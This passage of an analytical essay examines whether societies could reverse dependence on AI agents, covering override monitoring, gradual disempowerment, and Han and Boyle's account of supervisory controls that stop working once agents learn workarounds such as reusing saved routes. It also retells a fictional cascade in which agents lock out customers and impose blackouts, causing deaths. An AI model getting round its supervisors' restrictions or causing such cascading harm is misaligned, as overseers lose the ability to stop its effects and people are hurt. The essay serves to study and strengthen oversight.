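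Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. Overrides might fall because the AI has improved or because its supervisors have stopped paying attention. An organisation could tell these apart by inserting a few recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many its staff reject. Moon and Boudreaux recommend a broader test of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to.

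### Losing influence without losing a vote

People could also keep every vote and still lose influence. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, for example as workers and taxpayers. If AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens. A general strike brings the economy close to a standstill when people do 90 per cent of a country's work, but if they do only 10 per cent, the government can probably wait for the strikers to give up.

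Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in culture, as AI produces more of what people read and watch, and in government, as AI takes over administration. They think institutions could slowly stop serving human interests, and that this would be effectively irreversible. Moon and Boudreaux's measures might miss much of this change, since a parliament could depend less and less on its citizens even if all its members were human.

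In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and may do so before the technology arrives if they expect it to harm them. Jedlička concludes that AI's spread could change direction, reverse or lead to serious conflict.

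This is a good objection to treating the decline as automatic. But people have to oppose the decline while they still have some leverage, and if it is slow, many may not see a reason to act until later. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the forces that will shape AI's future, so the objection doesn't imply that reversal would be easy.

### Restrictions that stop working

Even people with full authority over a group of agents may find that their controls stop working. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) explains how this can happen as the agents learn. A supervisor usually restricts a group by controlling something the agents need. If the agents learn to manage without it, the restriction still operates but no longer prevents anything.

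In their example, some agents plan delivery routes, others check them, and others send out vehicles. Repair agents keep the communication links working. At first, every delivery needs a fresh route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Over time, the checking agents start saving routes they have already verified, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. When the supervisor next closes a region, a checking agent passes on a saved route and the vehicles go in anyway, even though every agent has stayed within its role.

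Han and Boyle propose setting up a second control before the first one fails. The system that sends out vehicles could require a current authorisation for each region, so an old route would be useless without a new authorisation. They call the switch to the second control a control handoff.

Their test is whether at least one authorised intervention still meets two conditions:

risk ≤ ε and service ≥ u

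Here ε is the highest acceptable chance of a forbidden result, even after the agents adapt, and u is the minimum useful service the intervention must preserve. The table applies the test with invented figures, setting ε at 1 per cent and u at 80 per cent of normal deliveries elsewhere.

| Intervention | Chance of a delivery into the closed region | Deliveries elsewhere | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
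| Withhold routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after they learn | 40% | 95% | No |
| Require a permit, after they learn | 0.8% | 90% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

A total shutdown always satisfies the risk condition but fails the service condition. If it is the only control left, the supervisor has to choose between allowing the forbidden deliveries and stopping all deliveries, which is a small-scale example of the argument's third step.

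Deliveries and compliance look the same whether or not the old control still works, until someone tries to close a region. A supervisor could check the control earlier by occasionally closing a quiet region as a drill. The supervisor also needs records, because if one agent has given another its authority to send vehicles and nobody logged it, the permit rule may still work, but the supervisor has no good grounds for relying on it.

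Han and Boyle use "reversible" to mean that a supervisor can stop the agents from producing an effect in future, even if past effects, such as a parcel already delivered, can't be undone. Their work is a research agenda without experiments, so nobody yet knows how often learning disables a restriction or how well handoffs work. They also leave open how to control agents that belong to several organisations, with no single supervisor who has authority over them all, as would be the case across a whole society.

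### Reasons to expect recovery

AI may spread slowly enough for people to notice its harms while they can still manage without it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's spread in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. If so, hospitals can learn from other organisations' failures before they depend on agents themselves, and the Collingridge dilemma becomes less severe.

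Pendleton and colleagues are more worried about the pace. They think adoption in critical infrastructure is moving faster than the ability to protect against its risks, and they want safeguards now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle with. Both views could be right, even within one company. A utility might take decades to hand over its control room but connect a risky forecasting tool this year, and slow organisations are also slow to reverse such changes.

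Competition between suppliers is another reason for optimism, since a customer can leave a supplier whose agents fail. This works best when the other suppliers have spare capacity. Suppose three equal suppliers each use 80 per cent of their capacity and one fails. The other two together can take on only half of its work. If all three rent computers from the same cloud company, a fault there could stop them all at once.

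Fallback systems can also limit dependence. Spain restarted its grid in eight separate areas, and PocketOS's customers rebuilt their bookings from emails and calendars when the database was gone. A fallback need not cost much to maintain. The firm with 100 dispatchers could keep 20 of them and train two new ones a year to replace those who leave, as long as all 20 get regular practice. But a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut those 20 jobs because agents do the work faster.

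Kapoor and colleagues favour this kind of preparation. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their optimism about the pace of change therefore doesn't mean they expect societies to recover without effort.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that Collingridge drew mainly on the 1960s and 1970s, and that industrial democracies have since controlled many risks from technologies they already depended on. In the United States, tighter controls cut deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power by 44 per cent, from an estimated 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, while Americans kept their electricity. Opponents of regulation often won at first, but the case for control grew stronger as the harm grew and cleaner methods improved.

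The recovery came too late for the people who had already died, and catching up late works only if the damage doesn't suddenly become irreversible in the meantime. Coal smoke was also a favourable case, because scientists understood how it did harm and could measure it. Civil aviation became safe differently, through backup systems and careful learning from small failures at a limited number of competent organisations. According to the same article, control is harder when the cause of harm is new, when the risk depends heavily on how people respond, or when a technology's abilities are broad and poorly defined. All three conditions seem to fit AI agents better than power stations, so although past recoveries show that deep dependence can be reversed, dependence on AI agents may not be reversible.

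### Imagined disasters

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional society-wide failure in July 2028. A small bug shuts down a major internet provider, and companies' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at other cloud firms mistake the requests for an attack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own machines, which makes electricity demand jump, and agents at the power utilities impose blackouts. Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances, investors' agents make share prices swing, and hundreds of people die.

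Parts of the story have real precedents, such as the trading firms' separate pauses in 2010 and the chain of disconnections in Spain's power grid. The sequence linking cloud companies, power, roads and markets is invented, and the essay acknowledges that experts could quibble with the details. In the story, people shut the markets and restore some order after days of chaos, so it describes a costly recovery rather than a permanent loss of control.

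*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption caused by AI. Games like these can reveal that nobody knows who should make a decision or that a plan is missing a step. But the designers chose the crisis, so the games are not evidence of how likely it is.

A city could test how much it depends on its dispatch agents by running a drill. It could switch them off on a quiet Sunday, with ambulances exempt, and record how many deliveries its staff can arrange by hand. If it repeated the drill every year, a falling number would show that the skill was disappearing while there were still enough dispatchers to teach it.
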